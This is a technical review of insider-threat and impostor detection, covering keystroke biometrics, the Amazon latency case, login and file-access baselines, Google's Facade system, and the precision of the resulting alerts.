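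Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026) combined a password check with a continuous check of free text in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*. The equal error rate was 3.77% for the password check and 10.05% for the continuous check. When set to accept 5% of impostors, the continuous check wrongly rejected about 16.5% of genuine samples. The two tests used different people's data, so the type of text may not explain the whole difference.

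In *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users*, Karim, Balagani and colleagues (2018) tested a working system for continuous checking on 736 people and concluded that checks based on normal computer use could be highly accurate on a large scale. *Assentication* (2017), which proposes recognizing people by how they sit, points out that few office jobs involve constant typing and that a pause could lead a system to lock out the rightful user. It also calls typing rhythm unstable because a person's timings can change greatly within one session, for instance when they switch from two hands to one.

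*Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) adds that timing is vulnerable to changes in the environment, fatigue and robots that imitate a person's typing. It proposes a glove that measures finger pressure and hand movement. Few employers could ask office staff to wear one, and it would give up the main practical advantage of keystroke dynamics, which is that it needs no hardware beyond the existing keyboard.

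### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

The largest public comparison of these systems uses typing samples from more than 185,000 people. Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues introduced it in *IEEE BigData 2023 Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC)* (2023) and reported further results in *KVC-onGoing* (2024). The samples came from an online typing test that Aalto University in Finland ran with a typing-course company. Each participant read, memorized and typed 15 English sentences averaging about 49 characters.

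The desktop part of the challenge gave competing teams data from 115,120 people for training and tested their systems on 15,000 others.

1. Five of a person's sentences served as the profile.
2. The system compared the person's other ten sentences with each of the five and averaged the results, which gave ten genuine scores.
3. It did the same with 20 sentences by other people. Ten came from people of the same gender and age group, and ten from people who differed in both.
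4. The main ranking applied one threshold to everybody.

The best of the eight systems compared came from a one-person team at the University of Buenos Aires. It had two branches, one meant to pick up short, common key sequences and the other to follow the user's decisions about what to type over time. Its EER on desktop keyboards was 3.33%, while the worst system's was 10.85%. The table shows how the winning system performed at other thresholds.

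| Impostor samples accepted | Genuine samples rejected, desktop | Genuine samples rejected, phone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 44.17% | 63.62% |
| 1% | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.60% |

A strict threshold that accepts only 1% of impostors would therefore reject about one in eight genuine sentences on a desktop keyboard. An employer who uses typing as a background alarm would probably prefer the threshold in the last row, which catches nine in ten impostor samples and flags about one genuine sentence in 200. Even that rate could produce many false alerts if the software checked every sentence employees typed.

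Results improved greatly when each person had their own threshold, with the best desktop system's average EER falling to 0.77%. However, the researchers chose each person's best threshold using the same 30 scores they used to measure the error. A company would have to set the threshold before it had seen any impostors, so 0.77% is a best case.

Copying a sentence leaves out much of what an employee does while writing an email, such as stopping to choose words, deleting half a line, pasting an invoice number or answering the phone. The participants also typed all their sentences in a row on one device, so the study did not test whether their profiles would still match on another day or another keyboard. Stragapede and colleagues acknowledge that mood, posture, the short time between samples and a change of device might all affect accuracy. None of the impostors tried to imitate another person's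 typing.

The participants were not much like an office workforce either. Most said they were from the United States, and all had chosen to take an online typing test. In the desktop test group, 39% were aged 10 to 17, and about 4% were 45 or older.

#### Differences by age and gender

At the threshold that gave the 3.33% EER, the winning desktop system was right 96.44% of the time for men and 95.82% for women, averaged across age groups. Accuracy was slightly lower for women in all six groups. It was lowest for women aged 45 to 79, at 94.42%, and highest for men aged 18 to 26, at 96.77%. The error rate for the older women was therefore about 1.7 times that for the younger men (5.6% against 3.2%). Accuracy combines false alarms with missed impostors, so these figures don't show whether older women would face more false accusations. The age pattern was different on phones, where the system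 was most accurate for the oldest men.

Stragapede and colleagues consider the differences small compared with those in face recognition and describe typing as relatively "privacy-friendly". But one of the systems gave clearly different scores to impostors who shared the rightful user's age group or gender and to those who did not, although it was meant only to tell whether two samples came from the same person. An impostor of the same age and gender as the victim would presumably be harder for it to detect. The scores also contain some demographic information, which an employer might not expect in a security tool.

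### How quickly typing profiles go out of date

Participants in the challenge typed everything in one sitting, so it could not measure drift, the change in a genuine person's behavior over time. Drift makes identification less accurate, an effect keystroke researchers call template ageing. To measure this effect, Parkinson and colleagues used data from 85 people at one institution who typed 40 assigned passwords, four times each, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. The passwords were 6 to 12 characters long, ranging from "action" to "cat@s7Rophic".

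The researchers compared profiles with samples from the same week and with samples from up to seven weeks later. They tested the scaled Manhattan distance, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, and two embedding models. One embedding model is a recurrent network, which processes keystrokes in sequence, and the other is a transformer, which can weigh all of them against one another. The table gives each method's EER.

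| Method | Same week | One week later | Seven weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scaled Manhattan distance | 21.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Decision-tree classifier | 17.2% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| Recurrent embedding model | 27.2% | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| Transformer embedding model | 14.6% | 18.4% | 25.5% |

Each extra week raised the chance of a wrong decision by about 1.7 percentage points on average. About a third of the transformer's total increase came in the first week. Fingerprints are far more stable. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of more than 15,000 people whose fingerprints remained almost as easy to recognize for up to twelve years, as long as the images were good.

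The cause of the ageing is less clear than its size. People may type an assigned password differently as they get used to it, and hand movements vary from week to week. In the fifth week, a COVID-19 lockdown forced participants to switch from university computers to their own, which was associated with a rise in the error rate of about half a percentage point. Eight weeks is too short to show how ageing affects accuracy over years of employment.

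#### Why the errors are higher than in the challenge

Even the best same-week result, 14.6%, is more than four times the challenge's best EER. One reason is that a password of 6 to 12 characters gives the software far fewer timings than a 49-character sentence. Parkinson and colleagues found that each additional character lowered the chance of a wrong decision by about two percentage points.

The training data differed even more. The challenge's models learned from more than 115,000 people, while each model in the password study learned from about 51. Both projects tested embedding models on people who were not in the training data, so that requirement alone cannot explain the gap. TypeNet, the recurrent model that the challenge's organizers entered as a baseline, had a desktop EER of 6.76%. A similar model in the password study had a same-week EER of 27.2%, worse than the simple distance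 formula. Parkinson and colleagues also had less computing power than the original developers of these models.

Training cannot explain the formula's poor result, because the formula does not learn from other people as the networks do. Its same-week EER was 21.0%, compared with 9.6% for a Manhattan distance in a well-known earlier test. Parkinson and colleagues suspect that the choice of passwords, the comparison across weeks and the use of every other test participant as an impostor contributed, but they could not separate these effects. The passwords were also assigned, and an employee who types their own password every morning might have a more regular rhythm.

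When the threshold was strict enough to accept only 1% of impostors, the methods rejected between 80% and 95% of genuine samples, averaged over all the time gaps. An employer could use such a score as one weak clue among several, but not as a reason to lock an account.

#### What re-enrollment can repair

Re-enrollment, which means collecting new samples and rebuilding the profile, can remove the errors that come from ageing. For the transformer, this would lower the error rate from 25.5% back toward 14.6%. It cannot lower the rate below that of a fresh profile, and a profile is fresh only briefly. Collecting more samples helped some methods but did not change this limit. Increasing the number of samples in the profile from one to five lowered the transformer's average EER from 23.0% to 21.2% but did not improve the decision-tree classifier.

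Parkinson and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate method and scheduling re-enrollment to deal with ageing, because the accuracy ranking of the four methods stayed the same at every time gap. Choosing a method because it ages slowly is not a promising alternative. They initially found three differences in how fast the methods age, but only one held up under a second statistical model. The least accurate method seemed to age most slowly, perhaps because it had less accuracy to lose.

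A company could see a different pattern of errors than the study did, because the researchers reset the threshold for each time gap and a company might leave it unchanged for months. As an employee's typing drifts from their old profile, a fixed threshold would probably produce more and more false alarms.

Like any profile update, re-enrollment can add an intruder's behavior to the employee's profile. The employer therefore needs separate proof of identity, such as a physical security key, when the system collects new samples.

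### The Amazon case

In 2025 Amazon discovered through input delay, not typing rhythm, that a North Korean was doing the work of an IT contractor who supposedly lived in Arizona. This is the best-known case of an employer catching an impostor through keystrokes. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, described it to Bloomberg, and other outlets reported his account.

A staffing firm had hired the contractor, and Amazon had sent a laptop to an address in Arizona. HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) reports that commands typed on the laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's systems in Seattle, when they should have arrived within a few tens of milliseconds. Schmidt concluded that the person typing was probably "half a world away". The security team found that someone was controlling the laptop remotely and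 traced the connection as far as China.

The Arizona address belonged to a woman who had set up the remote worker's laptop and forwarded the wages, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. In July 2025, a US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for helping to place North Korean workers at more than 300 companies.

Accounts differ on what first drew Amazon's attention. Underhill (2025), in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, writes that security monitoring flagged unusual behavior on the new laptop and that investigators then noticed the delay. PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff* also puts the alert before the wider interest in the delay. Heise online and ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* report that the delay raised the alarm. The more detailed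 accounts support the first version but do not describe the unusual behavior.

Amazon confirmed its suspicions with evidence other than the keyboard data. The worker's job application resembled those of other North Korean operatives, who often list the same schools and hard-to-check consulting firms abroad. The laptop had no access to sensitive systems, so the security team could watch the worker for a few days before cutting off access.

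#### Delay is not rhythm

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so distance alone adds little delay between Arizona and Seattle but tens of milliseconds across the Pacific. The 110 ms delay was a clue to the operator's location and to the remote connection, but it would have been the same whoever was typing.

A steady delay also has no effect on a typing profile. If every press and release arrives exactly 110 ms late, the dwell and flight times stay the same. A slow connection would disturb the rhythm only if the delay kept changing. So the North Korean worker could have matched their own typing profile perfectly, even though the delay exposed them.

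Amazon compared the worker's input delay with what it expected from someone in Arizona, so it did not need a history of the worker's behavior. A baseline built only from that history would probably have missed the delay, because it was presumably there from the first day.

A delay check can flag a genuine employee who is traveling or has a poor connection, and it can miss an impostor working from within the United States. A remotely controlled laptop registers a keystroke only after it arrives from the operator, so timing the journey from the laptop to Seattle would not capture the distance from Asia. Amazon must have measured some longer path or combined the delay with other signs, but the press accounts do not explain how.

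#### A search that was already under way

Schmidt said that Amazon would not have found the worker if it "hadn't been looking" for North Koreans. Between April 2024 and December 2025, the company blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean attempts to get work there. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put the count at nearly 3,900 a year later. These totals count attempts to get hired, so they don't show how many impostors a keyboard check can detect.

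Much of Amazon's search for North Korean IT workers takes place during hiring, before an applicant has a company laptop. Kell (2025), in *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, reports that Amazon trained AI models to detect signs such as a plus symbol before a US phone number, any of about 200 academic institutions that these applicants tend to list, and employers that do not exist. The company also holds more interviews in person and verifies identity at several stages of hiring.

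After hiring people, Amazon watches for suspicious computer use and checks the quality of their work. Schmidt told Kell that impostors write "markedly lower" quality code in the office than remotely, presumably because someone else does the remote work. This compares a person with their own past behavior, but it concerns skill and requires the employee to come to the office. In the contractor's case, the delay was useful because investigators could combine it with the remote connection, the application and what they already knew about the scheme.

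### What else typing data can reveal

A keystroke system can collect much more than an identity check needs. The raw data include the code of each key and the times it was pressed and released, so they contain the text itself, including passwords and sentences the employee deleted before sending. Software could calculate a vector on the employee's device and discard the rest, but the employer has to choose that design.

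Software may also be able to infer personal information from keystroke timings. The evidence reviewed here is strongest for age and gender. The challenge included thousands of people who had stated both, and one system's scores reflected age and gender even though it was not instructed to detect them. This is a pattern across groups and does not mean that the software can reliably infer any one employee's age. Stragapede and colleagues also cite earlier research on predicting gender, age, emotions and native language from typing.

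There is some support for the idea that tired people type differently. Both *Assentication* and the work on sensor gloves treat fatigue as a reason why systems fail to recognize genuine users. Inferring fatigue from a changed rhythm is much less certain, because a new keyboard, an injured finger or typing with one hand could also change it. An employer would have to rule out these explanations before treating slower typing as a sign of tiredness.

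The case for detecting employees' emotions from their typing is weaker. Researchers have tried to do this, but Stragapede and colleagues mention mood only as a possible influence on their results and did not measure it. A model would also need examples of an employee's typing matched to what the employee felt at the time. Security logs do not contain such examples, so a "stress" score based on those logs would be mostly guesswork.

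Typing data could plausibly reveal motor disease, because conditions such as Parkinson's disease affect the speed and regularity of finger movements. Medical researchers have therefore compared the typing of patients with that of healthy volunteers. However, a difference between groups is not enough to diagnose an individual. Few employees have the disease, so most of those flagged by even a fairly accurate test would be healthy, and security teams have no medical examinations to check the results against. An employee with a tremor might also fail the identity check and then have to disclose the condition to explain the alert.

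## How sign-ins, file access and working hours are modeled

An intruder in a stolen account may type very little, since reading files, downloading them and querying a database take only a few clicks. These actions still leave records, because company systems normally log who signed in and what they opened. Baselines of sign-ins and file access use these records, so they need no samples of an employee's writing or typing.

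### What the software measures

In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe a design they worked on at the bank Wells Fargo. For each sign-in, it records the time, device, browser, network address, location, application and authentication method, and whether the attempt succeeded. It then summarizes each user's latest 14 days, including how many applications, devices and network addresses appeared and what share of sign-ins succeeded.

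Other systems also model what employees do after they sign in. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used monitoring software that captured logins, file access, email, printing and web browsing on employees' computers. They turned the records into more than 100 features, such as the number of different workstations a person logged on to and the number of file events on removable drives. Splunk, whose security software includes UEBA, gives login frequency and the volume of data accessed as examples of what it baselines.

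Time of day needs its own treatment because averages can mislead. Someone who signs in at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. does not normally work at noon. Ghantasala and colleagues count a user's past sign-ins in each hour of the day and score a new one by how rare its hour is:

rarity = −ln((n + 1) / (N + K))

Here n is the number of past sign-ins in that hour, N is the total across all hours and K is the number of possible values, in this case 24. Suppose an employee has signed in 200 times, 80 of them between nine and ten in the morning. Another sign-in at that hour scores 1.0, and a first sign-in at three in the morning scores 5.4. The same formula works for devices, browsers and applications.

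### A moving average for each employee

For quantities such as files downloaded, a running average is often enough. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, update each user's average like this:

μₜ = α xₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) μₜ₋₁

The new average μₜ combines the latest observation xₜ₋₁ with the old average μₜ₋₁. Kausar and colleagues set α to 0.08, so the latest observation contributes 8% and the influence of older ones fades gradually. The anomaly score is the distance from the average, divided by the usual variation σ:

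score = |xₜ − μₜ| / (σₜ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The system caps scores at 6, so that one extreme value doesn't dominate.

A hypothetical finance analyst downloads about 40 files a day, with a usual variation of 10. On the last day of the quarter, the analyst downloads 200 files to close the books. The score is (200 − 40) / 10 = 16, which the cap reduces to 6, and the system raises an alert.

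The analyst probably did the same thing three months earlier, but the moving average has almost no trace of it. With one update per working day, an observation loses half its influence in about eight working days. After 63 working days, roughly a quarter, about 0.5% remains. A 14-day window would contain no record of the previous quarter end.

### The same download with a peer group

A peer group provides a standard that changes with the calendar. Ghantasala and colleagues compare a user's activity, m, with that of colleagues in a similar role:

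peer score = (m − median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)

The median is the middle value in the peer group. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of the colleagues' distances from that median. MAD measures how much the group normally varies, and one colleague with an extreme value hardly affects it. The factor 1.4826 puts MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation.

The table shows how the analyst's 200 downloads would score on two different days, with seven colleagues as the peer group.

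| Day | Colleagues' downloads | Median | MAD | Analyst's peer score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last day of the quarter | 150, 170, 180, 190, 210, 220, 240 | 190 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary day | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 45 | 10 | 10.5 |

If an analyst accesses 200 files on an ordinary day, the activity stands out, but at the end of the quarter it looks normal because the whole team is busy.

Comparing the analyst with the peer group removes a false alarm, but it can also hide theft. An intruder who copied 200 files from the analyst's account at the end of the quarter would get the same score of 0.3. Ghantasala and colleagues also suggest telling the system about expected events, such as a finance team's quarter-end work, but this has the same drawback. Both methods count the files without considering which files they are.

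### An isolation forest over whole days

An isolation forest considers many features together. It works on the principle that an unusual day is easy to separate from the others.

1. The software describes each employee's day as a list of numbers, such as files downloaded, applications used, failed sign-ins and hours active.
2. It takes a random sample of past days.
3. It picks a feature and a value at random and splits the sample there, for instance into days with more and fewer than 90 downloads. It keeps splitting until each day is alone.
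4. It repeats this to build many such "trees" and counts how many splits each one needs to isolate the new day.

If h is the average number of splits and n is the number of days in a sample, then

score = 2^(−h / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

and H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The term c(n) is roughly the number of splits that an ordinary day would need. For samples of 256 days it is about 10.2, so a day that the trees isolate after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 splits scores 0.44.

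The forest would probably flag the analyst's quarter-end day if the list contained the raw number of downloads, because few recent days would come close to 200. Late hours and rarely used applications would make the day easier to isolate. If the list contained peer scores instead, the downloads would look ordinary. The choice of features therefore affects the result at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Kausar and colleagues train a separate forest for each role, which is another way to compare employees with their peers.

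### Facade: whether an action fits the person

Counting activity cannot reveal the theft of a single valuable document. Google's Facade system instead scores each access by whether it fits the person. Google, which has more than 100,000 full-time employees, has used the system since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) is the main published account of such a system at a very large company.

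#### How it works

Facade splits every access into an action and a context. The action describes a document, database table or internal web service by listing who has opened it before and how often. Facade does not use the document's contents or whether the person viewed or edited it. The context describes the employee by job type, length of employment and colleagues, including people they meet with, people whose code they review, and people who share their manager or cost center. Google leaves out meetings marked private, personal accounts and general web browsing.

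Neural networks turn the action and the context into vectors, and the anomaly score is the cosine distance between them. The authorship model LUAR uses the same measure to compare texts. A budget that the analyst's colleagues often open will have a vector close to the analyst's, while a chip design that only hardware engineers open will have one far away. In the quarter-end example, each of the 200 finance files would get a low score regardless of how many the analyst opened, but a single chip design could get a high one.

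Google has few examples of real attacks, so it trains Facade only on ordinary activity, which it assumes is harmless. Suppose Alice opens a budget and Bob opens a source code file. The software treats both events as normal and creates two artificial anomalies by pairing Alice with the code and Bob with the budget. It uses ten mismatched pairs for every real one. Some of these pairs are actually normal behavior because the two people do the same job, but Kantchelian and colleagues found that a small share of such errors did not harm the model.

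They also prove that, under simplified conditions, a perfectly trained model ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)) = P(a | c) / P(a)

P(a) is the share of all accesses that involve action a, and P(a | c) is the same share for accesses by people in context c. Lift is P(a | c) divided by P(a), and the lower it is, the higher the anomaly score. If a document accounts for one in a million accesses overall but one in a thousand among people with the analyst's context, its lift is 1,000 and opening it is unremarkable. A rare document or an unusual job is therefore not suspicious by itself.

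Two further steps reduce the number of alerts. Facade drops a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues accessed similar things, because they probably had a shared business reason. It then groups each person's actions over the past week by similarity and adds up the highest score from each group. Hundreds of background requests triggered by one web page therefore count roughly once, while looking into five unrelated projects adds five scores to the total.

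#### How Google tested it

The training data covered one year and about 100 million documents, tables and services. The researchers reduced roughly 10 trillion logged actions to about 10 billion, partly by keeping only one access per person per resource in every two-hour period.

For the test, 15 employees volunteered to act as attackers for two weeks. Most were software engineers, and all had an interest in security. They used their own accounts to look for sensitive information on one of four subjects: a media-sharing platform, an unreleased hardware product, AI research or security research. The organizers did not tell them which files to look for, and company policy barred them from taking data out. Investigators used the volunteers' reports to find 980 attack events in the logs.

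The table shows what analysts would have found by reviewing the highest-scoring events or people. The daily workloads for events are approximate and based on an assumed 10 billion events a year.

| What analysts review | Reviews per day | What they find |
|---|---:|---|
| 3 in a million events | 80 | The highest-scoring attack event |
| 1 in 100,000 events | 270 | Four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product |
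| 1 in 10,000 events | 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and attacks on three of the four subjects |
| The highest-scoring people | 10 | 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers |

Because attack events are rare, the share of events reviewed is almost the same as the false alarm rate. The published rate of 0.0003% for single events is based on this, but at that setting analysts would find only one of the 980 attack events. Ranking people rather than single events is more practical. Ten reviews a day would cover less than 0.01% of the workforce, but they would miss 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers.

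Kantchelian and colleagues accept this trade-off because finding one suspicious event can lead investigators to the rest. They also assume, optimistically, that analysts recognize every attack they review.

The test also suited Facade because the organizers asked volunteers to look for information outside their normal work, which is what Facade measures. The test is weaker evidence of how well Facade detects an intruder who opens only the files that the account's owner uses every day. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work. The Unatrac intruder, who sent invoices from a finance chief's mailbox to the finance team, might have been hard for such a system to detect.

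#### What outsiders cannot check

Google has published the model's code and an example of how to prepare the data, so another company could build its own version. It has not released the logs, the trained model or the software that collects the data, so nobody outside Google can repeat the test. Google withheld them because they would reveal confidential details such as the number of contractors and how many people work on each project.

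Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade found several serious, previously unknown incidents within weeks of its introduction, but they don't say how many alerts analysts had to review to find them. They also checked that "certain categories of employees" were not over-represented among the people it flagged, without naming the categories or giving the results.

### Why most published accuracy figures say little about real offices

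Few researchers can get a company's internal logs, so many use the synthetic CERT dataset. It comes from the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and simulates logins, emails, web visits, file access and the use of removable drives from January 2010 to June 2011. Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection*, give these figures for its two most widely used versions:

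| Version | Employees | Malicious insiders | Activities | Malicious activities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 32.8 million | 7,323 |
| r6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 135.1 million | 470 |

In version r4.2, 7% of employees are malicious, which is presumably far more than in any real office. Version r6.2 has a more realistic proportion, but a system's detection rate depends on only five people. Three misuse their own access, one searches another user's computer, and one signs in as a supervisor with a stolen password. Results on this version are therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects account takeover.

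The larger problem is how the CERT dataset simulates employees who do nothing wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that it draws their behavior at random from fixed probabilities, which makes them much more predictable than the employees at Google. Real people change projects, help other teams and search for some things only once. A detector tested on data with few such irregularities may produce many more false alarms in a real office. Even on CERT, published systems often have false alarm rates of around 1%. At that rate, a company with 10 million events a day would get 100,000 false alarms.

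Five security experts also found CERT's data unrealistic. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had them rate the realism of 100 log entries from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while TWOS, which recorded real students in a security competition, averaged 4.25. The experts objected mainly to the content of CERT's entries, such as emails made of meaningless combinations of words. Yu and colleagues found CERT's daily activity patterns normal, so the low rating does not directly confirm the criticism that the behavior is too regular.

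Yu and colleagues also built a dataset in which language models play the employees of three imaginary organizations. The experts rated it 4.20. Four existing detectors achieved F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught, between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. A detector's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the test data. Since the new dataset is also a simulation, how well these detectors would do in an office remains unknown.

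Detection systems can look accurate in simulations. In one by Kausar and colleagues, the most elaborate version of their system identified 90% of the malicious insiders and raised no false confirmed alerts in ten runs. But 8 of the 42 simulated people in each run were malicious, almost one in five, and the same program generated both the normal activity and the attacks.

Even a realistic result may not apply to another employer. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) write in *Rising From the Ashes* that a model trained on one company's staff rarely transfers directly to another's, because every organization has its own roles and working habits. They add that current systems still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

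### Tests on real employees' records

The US military research agency DARPA arranged one of the few large tests on real staff through its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program. An unnamed organization supplied anonymized records of about 5,500 employees, who each generated about 1,000 recorded actions a day. A separate team led by CERT added realistic attacks to some of these employees' records. The researchers building the detectors learned which employees' records had been altered only after submitting their results.

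Senator and colleagues reported an AUC of up to 0.979, which is close to ranking every attack day above every normal one. But only about 0.08% of the days were attack days. Attack days were 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked days, which is still only about 5%, or two or three of the 50.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, continued the project with 16 months of data and 54 inserted attacks. They combined many detectors, including isolation forests, into a single ranking. It outperformed detectors designed for particular kinds of attack and came within 5% of the best individual detector, which an employer could not have identified in advance. They could not measure the true false alarm rate because nobody knew whether the real employees' records already contained attacks.

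Ghantasala and colleagues obtained much weaker results on real sign-ins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had used some of the accounts. Their isolation forest examined 13,102 days of individual users' activity, 60 of which included such an intrusion. With a target of ten alerts a day, it caught about 12% of the intrusion days, and fewer than 5% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 for a simple rule that counted the new computers each user connected to. In practice, an even smaller share of alerts would be correct, because the researchers kept every compromised account but only a tenth of the others.

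They then added artificial attacks to the same records. The forest clearly separated noisy attacks, such as a burst of failed sign-ins, from normal activity (AUC of 0.97 or higher). Its AUC was only 0.70 for a few successful sign-ins from one or two unfamiliar computers, the artificial attack that most resembles a quiet account takeover.

It is unclear how much peer groups help. In the DARPA data, Senator and colleagues got their best results by comparing each person's day with that person's other days rather than with colleagues' days. In the Los Alamos data, removing the peer scores raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77 but lowered the share of each day's ten highest-ranked alerts that were correct from 4.4% to 3.1%. That data contained no job titles, so Ghantasala and colleagues had to group people by similar activity. Groups based on real teams might work better.

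### What breaks a baseline

#### New hires and role changes

A new employee has no history, so everything they do is new. This is the "cold start" problem. Ghantasala and colleagues deal with it by starting from the average for the person's role and gradually replacing it with the person's own baseline:

baseline = n/(n + κ) × own baseline + κ/(n + κ) × role baseline

Here n is the number of events recorded for the employee, and κ controls how quickly the baseline shifts toward the employee's own behavior. If κ is 30, that behavior makes up a quarter of the baseline after 10 sign-ins and three quarters after 90. The design also ignores the novelty of a device or location until the employee has enough history. This avoids many alerts about new staff, but if someone steals a new employee's account during that period, an unfamiliar device attracts less attention.

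The role baseline offers a small chance of detecting a hired impostor because it comes from the behavior of other people in the role. An impostor whose hours or locations differ from theirs could stand out from the start. The comparison would be much less useful in a team that works remotely from many places.

After a promotion or transfer, a personal average with α at 0.08 and daily updates takes about 28 working days to close 90% of the gap between the old and new levels of activity. Facade adapts faster because it updates its record of each person's colleagues and role every day and does not store a profile tied to the individual. Even a model trained a year earlier detected the simulated attacks about as well as a recent one.

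#### Travel, leave and emergencies

Travel can change an employee's location, network address and working hours at once, much as an account takeover does. Comparing the employee with a peer group helps only if colleagues travel to the same place.

An employee's normal first day back from leave can look like a surge in downloads if the software counts days off as days with no downloads. After three weeks away, a daily average of 40 files falls to about 11. Software can avoid this by skipping days off. With a 14-day window, an employee who has been away for three weeks has no recent history, like a new hire.

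In an emergency such as a system failure, many people may work at night and open files they rarely use, which can trigger false alarms. Facade ignores actions that several similar people take, which should prevent some of these alarms, but not one about an engineer who repairs the system alone. This rule also depends on the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to control several similar accounts, which might be wrong if a company has hired several impostors onto one team.

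Neither Ghantasala et al. nor Kantchelian et al. measured false alarms separately for travelers, people returning from leave or emergency staff, so it is unclear how often these groups trigger false alarms.

#### A patient attacker

A moving average can adapt to an attack that grows slowly. Suppose an intruder in the analyst's account downloads two more files each day than the day before. The average rises too, and the daily count never exceeds it by more than 2 / 0.08 = 25 files. With a usual variation of 10 files, the anomaly score stays below 2.5. If the threshold is 3, the intruder can go from 40 files a day to 200 in 80 working days without setting off an alarm.

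Ghantasala and colleagues keep flagged events out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them, but that wouldn't help here because the system would never flag anything. Comparison with the peer group works better, because 200 downloads on an ordinary day would still get a peer score of 10.5, however slowly the intruder had reached that number. An intruder who takes only a few files at a time would remain hard to find. In the Los Alamos experiment, the AUC for a few night-time connections to unfamiliar computers was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

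Kantchelian and colleagues tested a related danger by adding the simulated attacks to Facade's training data as if they were normal. Facade could still find some attack events at the 1-in-100,000 setting when the data contained up to four copies of each, but with 256 copies it did worse than random selection. Opening the same document repeatedly also lowers the anomaly score of later accesses, although the first access still scores high.

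### AI agents in an employee's account

When an employee lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) use their account, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. This fits the definition of impersonation, except that the employee agreed to it.

An agent could disturb an employee's baseline in two ways. If the profile describes only the employee, an agent that opens hundreds of files at night may trigger an alert. If the profile also includes the agent's work, the range of normal behavior becomes so broad that an intruder's bulk download may fall within it. Separate profiles would help, but only if the software can distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

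There is little published evidence on how to baseline AI agents. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not work for them because it describes people through their meetings, code reviews and managers. They think their training method could be adapted but call the choice of suitable features an open question.

Ghantasala and colleagues include automated services among the users in their design. They measure how evenly spaced sign-in attempts are by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between attempts by the mean interval. A script that signs in exactly every 60 seconds gets a value of 0, while a person's irregular sign-ins give a much higher value. This may identify simple scripts, but an AI agent that waits for web pages to load or for its owner to reply could also have irregular intervals. The experiment used Los Alamos data from 2015 or earlier, so it could not test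 the method on today's agents.

Giving every agent its own credentials would probably be more reliable than guessing from behavior whether an agent or the employee is acting. The company could then log the agent's work separately from the employee's and limit what the agent may open. Separate credentials would not expose an intruder who runs an agent through a stolen employee account, because the log would still show only the employee's name.

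## How a score becomes an alert, and why most alerts can be wrong

Models of writing, typing and system access all produce an anomaly score, which becomes an alert when it passes a threshold the employer chose. The reliability of these alerts depends heavily on how rare impostors are. If one employee in 10,000 is an impostor, even a fairly accurate system will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

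### Calculating precision

Suppose a system makes N checks, and a share π of them (the base rate) involve an impostor. The system flags a share d of the impostors, where d is 1 minus the miss rate. It also flags a share f of the genuine employees, which is the false alarm rate. It therefore raises N × π × d correct alerts and N × (1 − π) × f false ones. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

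precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence. Here the evidence is the alert, which changes the probability that a given person is an impostor from π to the precision.

The best desktop system in the Keystroke Verification Challenge had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.33%, so at the EER threshold it would flag 3.33% of genuine samples and catch 96.67% of impostors. If a company used it to check 10,000 employees once a day, and one of them was an impostor, it could expect about 333 false alarms a day (9,999 × 0.0333) and slightly less than one correct alert. The probability that a flagged person was the impostor (the precision) would be about 0.29%, which is 29 times the 0.01% probability before the alert but still very low.

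The table shows the same company with other thresholds. The first two rows use the typing system's measured error rates. The last two use hypothetical rates, which are generous because a threshold that strict would normally miss more than 10% of impostors.

| False alarm rate | Impostors caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.33% | 96.67% | 333 | 0.3% |
| 0.51% | 90% | 51 | 1.7% |
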